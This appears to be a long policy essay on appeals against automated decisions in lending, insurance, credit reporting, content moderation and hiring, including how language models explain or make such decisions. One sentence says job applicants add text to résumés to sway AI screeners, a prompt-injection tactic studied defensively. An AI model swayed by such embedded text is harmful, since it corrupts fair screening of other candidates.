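Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 10,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of the appealed cases. That correction rate is excellent by the standards of the experiments, yet 9,600 people remain wrongly refused. Even if reviewers corrected every appealed case, 9,500 would remain, because those people never appealed. An agency therefore cannot answer criticism of such a system by pointing to its appeals desk.

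The argument is weaker against review as a remedy for one person. Testing an algorithm in advance would not have found the payment that someone later matched to Ana's file by mistake, and without a review she cannot get the refusal overturned. Green's proposal and a right to review solve different problems, so an agency should not be able to offer one in place of the other.

Keeping proper records also makes it harder for a decision maker to use review as an excuse. For each case, the records should include what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, what the person submitted, and the reasons for the outcome. If reviewers reverse 40 refusals because of the same payment-matching fault, the lender has evidence that it must repair the system and look for other customers with the same false entry, including those who never appealed. Someone outside the lender must also be able to see the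 records. Otherwise the lender could reverse the 40 refusals without repairing the fault.

Independence also matters. A reviewer who reports to the manager responsible for the model, or whose bonus depends on confirming its results, has a personal stake in finding that the model was right. A separate team helps, and there is a good case for a reviewer outside the organisation when a decision has severe consequences, such as one about benefits or dismissal. This costs more, but the organisation has already saved money by automating the original decision.

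Records would also make disputes like Uber's much easier to resolve. Anyone checking whether a person reviewed a permanent deactivation in 2021 should be able to look up who opened the case, when, and what they wrote. The organisation controls that evidence, so if it cannot produce any, a regulator should presume that no meaningful review took place. In 2023 the Amsterdam court took a similar approach to Uber's account of its staff.

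## Appeals as people use them

A reviewer can correct a mistake only in a case that reaches her, and most cases never do. To get a wrongful refusal overturned, Ana has to get through six steps: learn that the lender made a decision about her, find out where to appeal, obtain grounds, file in time, have someone consider her evidence, and receive the loan. If four in five people who reached each step got through it, only about 26% would get through all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A procedure can therefore fail most of the people who need it even if no single step looks especially hard.

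### Health insurance

Americans who buy their own health insurance through the federal marketplace rarely appeal denied claims. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF, insurers denied about 85 million claims for in-network care in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these, or about one in 320, and insurers upheld their decisions in 66% of the appeals. Patients who lose may be able to go to an independent reviewer outside the company, but only about 4% of lost appeals went to one. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they had a right to an outside appeal.

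The figure of one in 320 overstates the problem. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, and a patient loses nothing when an insurer rejects a duplicate. But even in the survey, which counted people instead of claims, only one in ten of those who had had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

People in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, appeal more often and usually win. Their insurers must approve many treatments in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year. Of these, 11.5% were appealed, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. Rates varied widely between insurers. At Kaiser Foundation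 Health Plan, only 1.6% of denials were appealed and about half of the appeals succeeded, while Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials its patients appealed.

Neither set of figures shows whether software or a person made each decision. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether automated denials are wrong more often than others.

### What a reversal rate can tell

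The 80.7% reversal rate covers only denials that people appealed. There is little reason to expect these to be like the denials people accept, so the rate does not show that four in five of all denials are wrong.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them appeal and 16 win. The reversal rate is 80%. If every ruling on appeal is right, the lender wrongly refused at least those 16 people, or 1.6%. It rightly refused at least the 4 who lost, so at most 996 refusals, or 99.6%, were wrong. The appeals reveal nothing about the other 980. In general, with N refusals, A appeals and R reversals,

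R/N ≤ share of refusals that were wrong ≤ (N − A + R)/N

This gives a range of 9.3% to 97.8% for Medicare Advantage. For marketplace insurance, the range is roughly 0.1% to 99.8%, which provides almost no information.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would push the reversal rate above the share of all decisions that are wrong. But some people with strong cases are too ill or frightened to appeal, or don't know that they can, so serious mistakes may never enter the statistics. The reversal rate alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

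It is also a poor measure of how well an appeals system works. KFF gives figures for traditional Medicare, the government's own plan, in 2022. Multiplying the share of denials that people appealed by the share of appeals they won gives the share of all denials that an appeal reversed:

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
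| Hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Appeals about equipment had by far the highest success rate, but they reversed the smallest share of denials. An organisation could raise the success rate of its appeals by making them so tedious that only people with overwhelming evidence file one.

Not every reversal corrects a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, in which case the appeal succeeded on new evidence. An insurer that sees many such cases should improve its request form, which would spare patients the delay.

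To find out how many refusals are wrong, a decision maker has to review some that nobody appealed. Suppose Ana's lender picks 100 of the 980 unappealed refusals at random, reviews them carefully and finds 10 mistakes. Its best estimate is then that about 11% of all 1,000 refusals were wrong. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure probably lies between 7% and 19%. Without the sample, the lender would know only that it was between 1.6% and 99.6%.

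### Credit reports

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did something similar for credit reports in a 2012 study. It selected 1,001 people at random, and a study associate helped them look for errors in their reports from the three national credit bureaus. The FTC encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit, then compared the old reports with the new ones. One in five had a verified error, and one in 20 had an error serious enough that they could be denied a loan or charged more for one, according to *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The centre adds that studies by the magazine publisher Consumer Reports in 2021 and 2024 found similar shares.

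The study measured errors among people in general, but how disputes end for people who file them on their own is largely unknown. The results of the credit bureaus' own dispute procedures are not public, according to ProPublica (2026), a US investigative newsroom. The best available substitute is complaints to the CFPB. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) records 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting in 2025. In 88% of those that reached a company, the person said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company. Companies closed 40% with some relief other than money, usually a change to the report, and 51% with only an explanation.

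That average includes a steep fall at one company, Experian. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in people's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. The rate at Equifax, the third bureau, did not fall in a similar way. Equifax had agreed to reform its dispute process under a binding order just before the Trump administration took over the CFPB and cut back its enforcement.

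The number of errors in Experian's files can't plausibly have fallen by 95% in a year. The share of complaints that brought relief also fell in 2021, from nearly 25% to under 2%. The CFPB (2023) reported that the bureaus had stopped reviewing most complaints because they suspected, without evidence, that third parties had sent them. In both years the relief rate mainly reflected how the companies handled complaints. The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate and come from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. Some probably do, so a change to a report doesn't prove that the old entry was false.

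ProPublica describes a case much like Ana's. An accountant in Colorado found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report, and her credit score dropped by about 85 points. She disputed the entry twice with the bureaus, then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt. She wrote again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she did not owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the letter came from her. In January 2026 she sued. Better explanations would not have helped her, because she already knew about the error, knew where to dispute it and had excellent evidence. She needed someone to read that evidence.

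Staffing may be part of the reason. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million entries. If they had checked every entry themselves, they would have had about 32 seconds for each, assuming each worker worked 250 eight-hour days. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff, but won't say how many.

The refusal may come from a lender's model, and software may have matched the debt to the wrong person. Software also handles much of the dispute. *Automated Injustice*, a National Consumer Law Center report written nearly 40 years after the 1970 law that created the right to dispute an entry, described the bureaus' investigations as automated and perfunctory. A bureau that checks a disputed debt only against the creditor's computer records will repeat any error in them.

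### Social media

Automation is easier to document on social media because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report each moderation decision. In a recent six-month period, they reported 3.8 billion decisions to the European Commission's public database, and 43% were fully automated.

Users can appeal to the platform first. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. If platforms made decisions at the recent pace throughout those two years, users appealed about 1% of all decisions, though the counts of appeals and decisions may not cover exactly the same platforms. The Commission does not say how many of the reversed decisions were made by software.

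Users can also take a case to one of several independent bodies that EU countries have certified to settle such disputes out of court. Most charge users nothing, because the platforms pay the costs. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but don't have to follow the ruling.

The figures from one of these bodies show how many people drop out after filing. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it received more than 24,000 disputes. About half were ineligible, either because they lacked information or because they concerned matters outside its remit, such as hacked accounts. By the end of March it had decided 10,285 of the eligible cases:

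| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User won by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| User won after a review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform won after a review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users' success rate was 88% when default rulings were included, but 59% among the cases in which someone looked at the content. A default ruling reasonably penalizes the platform for not cooperating, but it doesn't show that the platform's decision was wrong.

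People who lost an account fared worst. The centre received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, over 5,000 of them within its scope. It saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases and overturned about a third of those suspensions, or roughly 50. Most of the other eligible users got a default ruling or were still waiting, and the centre says it hears every week from frustrated users who expected more.

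Users may win an appeal and still not get what they asked for. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports results from User Rights, a similar body in Berlin. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings, though it too decided many of them without the content. The share of people who got what they had asked for was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have reasons to want the system to grow, though the low figure for Meta does little to promote it.

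User Rights also gives platforms a chance to reverse their decisions before it rules, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended with the platform doing so. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. An outside complaint can bring a quick correction if the platform is willing to reconsider, but otherwise the user may wait for a favourable ruling that the platform then ignores. Appeals bodies should therefore publish the share of complainants who received a remedy, because a ruling alone does little for a person who wants her account back.

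### What people need in order to appeal

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain, to find out what would help them appeal. The interviews were about a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not put into use, to help staff decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. Each participant read a made-up letter from their own city accusing them of an illegal rental, with a possible fine of up to €21,750 and six weeks to object by telephone. Participants then received an information sheet about the system, listing the features that had raised their risk score. The researchers asked what they would dispute, how they would do it, and what else they would want to know.

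Participants wanted information to help them understand the decision and act on it. They wanted to discuss that information with officials and outsiders such as legal advisers, and to get support from other people in the same position. They also wanted to know who in the city administration was responsible for what. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision takes cooperation between citizens, officials and third parties, and that an individual appeals process is not enough.

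These participants were unusually well equipped. They had homes to rent out, and two thirds had a background in computing, engineering, law or business. The accusation they faced was also fictional. If even they wanted help, people with less education and more to lose probably need it more.

For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) held group interviews in three villages near Chennai, India, with 20 land-deed applicants from the Irula, an Indigenous community. They also interviewed officials, as well as staff of a charity that helps the applicants. In the Boston area, they interviewed six people who had sought housing assistance, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing officials. No algorithm was involved in either place, so the study can help test the assumption that people struggle to appeal mainly because they can't understand the software.

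Many obstacles arose before anyone was refused. The Indian applicants lost a day's income each time they travelled to a government office, and officials sometimes claimed never to have received their applications. In Boston, people generally had 10 days to answer a letter from the housing authority. One case manager noticed that staff were demanding documents that state rules did not require. If the case manager had not noticed, an undocumented immigrant who couldn't supply them might have been denied.

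Fear also kept people from appealing. Irula applicants worried that officials would retaliate, and residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the housing list for not supporting him in an election. They were still willing to press their claims, especially in joint letters from several families. In Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador did not want to appeal, because she was grateful to live in the United States and did not want "to stir up trouble". With a case manager's help, she appealed a refusal of priority status and won. Afterwards she still did not understand why the housing authority had refused her, and said she would not appeal again.

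She needed someone else to understand the decision and stay with her until the process was over. Karusala and colleagues call this kind of help accompaniment, a term from global health. It combines practical help with solidarity, and the person receiving it judges when the work is done. Her case is hard to fit into most research on explanations, which assumes that a person must understand a decision to contest it.

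That last condition matters because a helper can also push someone into a dispute she would rather avoid. The woman from El Salvador had said she didn't want to appeal. If she was reluctant because she mistakenly believed an appeal could endanger her, explaining the real risks respected her wishes better than leaving her alone. If she understood the risks and still didn't want to appeal, her case manager should have accepted that. Either way, a system that waits for people to complain will miss those who feel they have no right to. A housing authority could help them without requiring the courage to complain, for example by phoning an applicant about a missing document before sending a refusal.

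Helpers also need their own tools. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors on an interface for challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. They studied what the counsellors needed to know, turned this into a list of requirements, and then built and tested rough and polished versions. The counsellors cared most about getting information on the procedure and exploring the model's predictions themselves. They wanted short, plain explanations that took account of how a client might feel on reading them. The explanations helped the counsellors find grounds for a challenge and discuss them with clients, but the counsellors still considered human intervention essential.

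This suggests giving the affected person and their helper different information. The person should get a short letter with the decision, the reason, the deadline and the name of someone who can help. If the person agrees, the helper should get the full file, the rules and a way to test corrected facts. Sending everything to everyone would satisfy people who want information, like Yurrita and colleagues' participants, but it wouldn't help those who will never read it. Dealing only with helpers would leave out people who can manage alone or who live where no helper is available.

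### Appeals that software writes or reads

Language models can now draft an appeal in seconds, which removes one obstacle. Some of the Irula women said that, unlike educated people, they could not "speak well or courageously". A language model could help them write, translate for an immigrant in Boston or remind her of a deadline, but it could not go with people to a government office, persuade an official to find a lost application or protect them from retaliation.

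There is little evidence on how such tools affect the number of appeals. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) lists language models and AI agents among the things that create more work for companies and the government, alongside credit repair firms and people who give credit advice on social media, but it doesn't estimate how many complaints AI wrote or how often those succeeded. Complaints to the agency about all financial products rose from about 352,000 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before chatbots could write a convincing letter, and reached 6.6 million in 2025. AI therefore can't have started the growth, though it may have sped it up later. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that were appealed was 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so these tools had not visibly changed patients' behaviour by then.

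Making appeals easier to file may help people with justified complaints, but it may also overload the reviewers. Suppose a lender's reviewers receive 1,000 appeals a month, of which 300 are justified, and they recognise 90% of these, making 270 corrections. Drafting tools then raise the number of appeals to 3,000, of which 500 are justified. If the same reviewers have a third of the time for each case and recognise only half of the justified appeals, they make 250 corrections, fewer than before even though more wronged people have appealed. With enough staff to keep recognising 90%, they would have made 450.

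Credit reporting shows signs of both effects. The three bureaus reported relief in 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, according to an undated CFPB statement, so the surge in complaints coincided with more corrections. But replies slowed, and by mid-2025 each bureau was taking more than 50 days on average. The bureaus also reuse their answers. The CFPB found replies that companies had used almost word for word more than 1,000 times.

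The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. It now tells people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before they complain, asks those who create online accounts to verify an email address and a telephone number, and is considering a way for companies to turn away users who seem to be abusing the process. Some of this is sensible, since firms that dispute accurate debts in bulk take up time that people with real errors need. But filters aimed at third parties can also shut out helpers many people depend on. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a congressional subcommittee found that the credit bureaus' methods of spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate complaints. For example, TransUnion rejected the letter from the accountant in Colorado as someone else's, although she had written it herself.

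A better filter would check whether the person authorised the complaint and what evidence came with it, regardless of who or what wrote the text. Fluent writing was never a good sign of a justified appeal, so reviewers lose little if everyone's letters become fluent. A form with fields for the disputed entry, the correct fact and a document proving it would also help reviewers recognise a weak appeal quickly, however long the attached letter.

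Organisations that save money by automating decisions should pay most of the cost of extra appeals and outside reviewers. The EU's rule that platforms pay for out-of-court disputes follows this logic, because a platform that makes fewer mistakes should face fewer disputes. But platforms also pay when a complaint is hopeless, so the bodies that settle disputes need a quick way to reject such complaints.

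Decision makers will be tempted to let software judge appeals too, which could work well in simple cases. If Ana sends a bank statement showing that the account number on the missed payment isn't hers, a program could correct her file within seconds and recalculate her score. She would have no reason to mind that no person was involved, since she would have got what she asked for.

A program that rejects appeals using the same file as the original model is likely to repeat that model's mistakes, and a second automated refusal may lead the applicant to believe, wrongly, that someone has considered her evidence. Karusala and colleagues cite research in which people preferred human reviewers because a person offers more room for dialogue and influence. A lender could therefore let software grant appeals but not reject them, and send the rest to a person. In the earlier example, if software could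 safely settle 1,500 of the 3,000 appeals, the reviewers would have twice as long for each remaining appeal. The lender would have to check a random sample of the automatic approvals, because people will soon learn what kind of document the software accepts, and some will forge it.

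## Decisions made or explained by language models

Besides drafting appeals, language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text, can explain decisions or make them. A benefits agency may apply its rules with ordinary software and use a language model only to write the letter that explains the result. The agency can then check the letter against its rules. An employer may instead give the model a résumé and a job description and ask whether to interview the applicant. That decision depends on how the model happens to respond, so the employer has no such rules to check an explanation against.

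### True reasons that do not help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested explanations like the agency's. One case concerns a family applying for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar families with net assets over $100,000 and, separately, families that own a home suitable to live in. This family fails both rules. Given the rules and the application, a language model explained that the family's assets were over the limit. This was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the housing authority will still refuse it because of the home.

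The explanation lacks recourse validity, the property that changing what an explanation cites can change the decision. Let x be the applicant's record, C the features the explanation cites, and G the features that describe what the applicant is asking for. If D is the rule system's decision, the explanation is recourse-valid when

D(y) = allow, for some record y that differs from x only in features that are in C and not in G

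Leaving out G means that a student who cannot get one type of grant does not count as having recourse just because she could ask for another type.

In this framework, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever else the record contains. To get a different decision, the applicant has to change at least one fact in every reason. Knowing a single reason is therefore enough only if it shares a changeable feature with every other reason. The two reasons for refusing the family, its assets and its home, have no feature in common, so the family would have to change something in both.

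Suppose Ana's lender replaced its score with two rules. It refuses anyone with a missed payment who earns less than $50,000, and anyone with a missed payment who has less than $5,000 in savings. Both rules apply to Ana. A letter that cites only the first rule is recourse-valid, because if the missed payment is an error, correcting it would get her approved. If she really missed the payment, she can change only her income and savings. Raising only her income, as the letter suggests, would not get her the loan, because the second rule would still apply.

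An agency can check for this problem before a model writes anything, because it depends only on the rules. Arunkumar V examined seven rule systems, four that control access to computing resources and three that cover eligibility for US food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of them, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. In the seventh, the reasons all involved the user's role, so any one of them was enough.

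### How twenty models did

The study scored 141,750 explanations from 20 language models, based on 420 refusals, half of which had several reasons. Another language model identified the features each explanation cited. One author checked 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on recourse validity for 95% of them.

Five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of the refusals with several reasons. The range was 44% to 97% for mid-sized open models and 23% to 70% for small ones. All groups did worse as the reasons multiplied:

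| Reasons for the refusal | Facts that must change (average) | Small open models | Open models with reasoning turned on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 4.5 | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Checking whether the stated reasons are true does not reliably catch these failures. An explanation is recourse-valid if changing exactly the facts it names would make the request succeed. Checks were measured by how often they scored a random valid explanation above a random invalid one, where guessing would achieve 50%. For small open models, checking for a true reason achieved 93% when there was one reason for the refusal, but 49% when there were several. Language models that graded the truth of the reasons achieved 56% to 62%. When they were asked instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts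 named, the best grader achieved 97% and the worst 67%. An agency that tests its letters should therefore check whether acting on them would work, and should test the grader too.

Telling three of the smaller models to explain what the person should change made almost no difference to the share of valid explanations. Telling models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised that share by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with much room to improve. The three smaller models did best, at 95% on average, when ordinary code worked out all the reasons and the language model only put them into words. Hiding the rules lowered the share of valid explanations. For the strongest open model, it fell from 97% to 58%, and on the housing cases from 100% to 15%.

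An agency that owns its rule system should therefore compute the reasons from that system and use the language model only to word them. This also addresses a worry in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that an agency's AI might write justifications after the fact to discourage appeals, instead of giving the actual reasons. The article notes that officials can do this too.

A recourse-valid explanation can still give bad advice. Ana could respond to the letter about the first rule by earning more, and the lender would then refuse her under the second. Arunkumar V tested for this by applying the specific changes that explanations proposed and running the rules again. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, between 37% and 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but the advice as written worked in 8% to 56% of cases.

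The study drew refusals evenly from all possible combinations of facts, so these figures do not measure how often real applicants receive useless explanations. Under the housing rules, 2,292 of the 2,304 combinations lead to refusal. Real applicants probably fail fewer rules at once, since many know the main conditions before they apply. The study does show which refusals need more than one reason in the letter. US guidance to lenders is that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but someone with five independent grounds for refusal needs to know all five, or at least that there are others.

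### When the model makes the decision

Ana's lender used three features, so she could ask about each of them. A language model that reads a résumé has no fixed list of features, and its decision may depend on the wording or layout. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) presented the same qualifications in different ways to small open models. The most accurate model reversed 29.6% of its choices between candidates, and another reversed 41.4%.

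The order of résumés can affect which candidate a language model chooses. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on 210 constructed résumés for 14 jobs. All four chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's résumé came second, and two chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that résumé came first. Some applicants add text to their résumés to sway the software. Separating applicants' text from the employer's instructions reduced the effect of these additions, but more in some models than in others.

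A language model may also answer differently when given the same application again. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared two ways of screening constructed résumés with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One used a single request containing both the résumé and the job. The other used two copies of the model, one representing the employer and one the candidate. The study ran each method three times on 191 borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, and with the single-request threshold set so that both methods passed about the same number, the outcome varied between runs for 15 applications under the single-request method and 28 under the two-copy method. In all three runs, the single-request method passed the same 43 applications and the two-copy method passed the same 36, but only 24 applications were in both groups.

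This conflict resembles the predictive multiplicity that Freiesleben and colleagues treat as a ground for contesting a decision, but it can arise within a single model. Gao and Jiang had no record of who would have done the job well, so they could not tell which method led to better choices.

An employer should not answer an appeal just by running the model again. Suppose a model rejects an applicant in 60% of runs. If she appeals twice and gets a new run each time, her chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. An equally qualified applicant who accepts the first answer has a 40% chance. It would be fairer to run every application several times from the start and send those with mixed results to a person.

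Random variation also makes counterfactuals harder to interpret. In one of Roy and colleagues' tests, a model scored two résumés 55 and 78, although they differed only in surname. They found no significant effect of surnames overall, and some differences went in the opposite direction, so this gap alone does not show discrimination. An applicant who could test one change, as Huang and Grote propose, would need to run the model many times with and without it.

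*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the causes of a language model's odd behaviour by editing the input and collecting 30 answers to each version. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A full investigation includes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

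Running these tests on a past decision requires the original model, but developers replace and retire models. An employer that runs an open model can keep a copy, while one that pays for access to a developer's model depends on the developer to keep that version available. If the old version is gone, a test on its successor shows only what the successor would do. The employer should then judge the application again instead of defending a decision it can no longer examine.

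### Asking a model to explain itself

It would be simpler to ask the model what would have changed its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task used only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every possible record and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

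When asked for any counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. Asked how a cheaper house could pass $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which is a correct answer but gives the owner almost no useful information. When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to propose one that was too small. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

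Random variation does not explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that failed under the original wording also failed under every other wording. They also read another model's reasoning, in which the model treated the task as a question about an outside classifier and did not try to predict its own answers.

A later study found that larger models do better on a simpler test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another, then to edit each text just enough to change their own decision. The table shows how often the edit changed the decision.

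| Task | Llama, smallest to largest | Qwen, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4% to 89% | 12% to 87% |
| Whether a statement follows | 20% to 89% | 51% to 94% |

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. The studies are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text but could not find the smallest edit that would have worked. A large model may therefore make edits that reliably reverse its decision but change more of the text than necessary.

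Kalyvas and colleagues also had models list the words behind a decision, then change only those words. The edits were usually smaller and closer to what human readers had marked as important, but they tended to change the decision less often. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83%. A change that makes an explanation more convincing can therefore also make it a worse guide to what the model does.

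Newer models also leave influential factors out of their explanations. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude, GPT and Gemini models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort. Each model chose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients and named the three facts about the client that had most influenced its choice. The researchers then changed one fact at a time. In 57.6% of cases, a fact the model had not named affected the choice more than at least one of the three it had named.

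The commercial models in Arunkumar V's study did much better, but they were explaining written rules in the prompt. A model has no such text describing how it makes its own decisions. The employer should treat the model's explanation as a guess about which facts mattered, and check it by changing those facts and running the model again.

### What a reviewer needs on record

To repeat a decision, a reviewer needs the application exactly as the model received it, the full instructions, the model version and its settings. The employer should also keep the original answer, because a new run may produce a different one.

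The record must also separate evidence from exceptions. Suppose a job requires a nursing licence and an authorised manager waives the requirement for one candidate. If the record says that the candidate met the requirement, a rejected applicant who also lacks a licence cannot tell whether the model misread a résumé or the manager made an exception. Roy and colleagues found that an instruction to a model can cause this kind of confusion. In all 93 cases in which an instruction reversed the model's decision, its account of the evidence or its reasons contained a new error, compared with 8 of the 2,098 cases in which the decision stayed the same.

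*Distance from the Truth* (2026), on checks of business customers, recommends that a corrected record keep the original source and decision and add the corrected evidence, the reason for the correction and the new outcome. It also warns that an explanation written by AI is not new evidence. If a model relies on the false entry in Ana's file to write that she "has a history of late payment", the lender must not count that sentence as a second source.

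When a person approves an AI system's proposal, a log of the approval alone does not show what they checked. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes attaching evidence to each proposal and recording how the reviewer intervened.

Records are a greater problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or making bookings with little supervision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about such systems. Thirty-seven clearly described a record of what the agent did, but only two described a way to repair the effects of a wrong action. Only one described a way for people to challenge an action, and it was a general proposal for contestable AI rather than an account of an agent. One person did most of the classification, the sample was not random, and companies may have procedures they do not publish. Still,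 the large difference suggests that developers keep these records mainly to fix and evaluate their software.

Keeping full logs can expose private messages and let employers monitor staff. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier and showing different people different parts of its record. An affected person might see only the action that concerned her, who was responsible and how to correct it.

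### What appeals add to the oversight of advanced systems

As AI systems take on longer tasks, their operators check fewer of the steps, and the same system may carry out a task, test the result and write the report. An affected person can then supply evidence from outside the system. Such evidence matters because only four of Shi and DiFranzo's 63 sources clearly described a check independent of the system taking the action.

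Appeals can also reveal wrongful rejections, which never show up in an employer's own results, just as wrongful refusals never show up in a lender's. But nobody appeals a mistake in their own favour, so an employer still needs other ways to find those mistakes.

An appeal can correct an error only if the decision is identifiable, a person knows about it, someone can show the error, and someone can reverse the decision. The table shows how these conditions apply to three uses of AI.

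| Condition | Hiring screen | Agent negotiating with a third party | Small harms to many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable decision | Yes, the rejection | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Person who knows about it | Usually, but she may not know a model was involved | Often not | Rarely |
| Error someone can show | Sometimes | Rarely without the agent's record | Only by comparing many users |
| Someone able to reverse it | Yes, until the job is filled | Sometimes | Only for future users |

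A hiring screen comes closest to meeting all four. If an employer tells a programmer that her résumé shows no database experience when it lists three years, she can point to the line. That is enough to start a review under Huang and Grote's lower standard, though not to prove that she should get an interview. If she lost because her résumé came first in a comparison, only the employer can find out, by reversing the order and running the model again. It has good reason to do so. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models do not consistently choose the better-qualified candidate. The employer also has to hear appeals before it fills the job, because afterwards it may have little to offer except consideration for the next one.

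Complaints are more useful as warnings if someone can combine them. Suppose 50 employers use the same model to screen 20,000 people each, and a fault causes one wrongful rejection in every 10,000 applications. The model wrongly rejects 100 people, and if 5% of them complain, there are five complaints. If each complaint goes to a different employer, each employer may dismiss it as a single odd case. A developer that receives all five, with the résumés and the model version, might notice what they have in common. Shi and DiFranzo point to research on how such reporting could handle large numbers of incidents and unfamiliar kinds of failure. Employers would need the applicants' permission to pass the cases on, or would have to remove personal details first.

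The second case is harder because the affected person isn't the one using the agent. Suppose Ana eventually gets her van and starts her delivery business. A shop's AI agent collects offers from couriers, confuses her firm with another that has terrible reviews, and signs a contract with a competitor. Ana only knows that the shop never replied. Even if she suspects a mistake, she can't see the agent's record and has no identifier to quote when she asks about it.

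The shop may be unable to cancel the contract. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish repairing an effect from retrying the task, and a new round of offers would not give Ana the lost work. The shop could correct its record of her firm and consider her next time. It would be better to have a person check before the agent signs. Shi and DiFranzo recommend saving such checks for actions that are important or hard to undo, because people who have to approve every step soon stop paying attention.

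Not everyone who loses a deal should have a right to appeal. A human buyer can ignore Ana's offer without giving a reason, and using software does not by itself create a duty to explain. Her claim is stronger if the agent cancels an existing booking or changes her account, or if the false information about her firm will affect later decisions. In those cases, the shop should tell her what happened and whom to contact.

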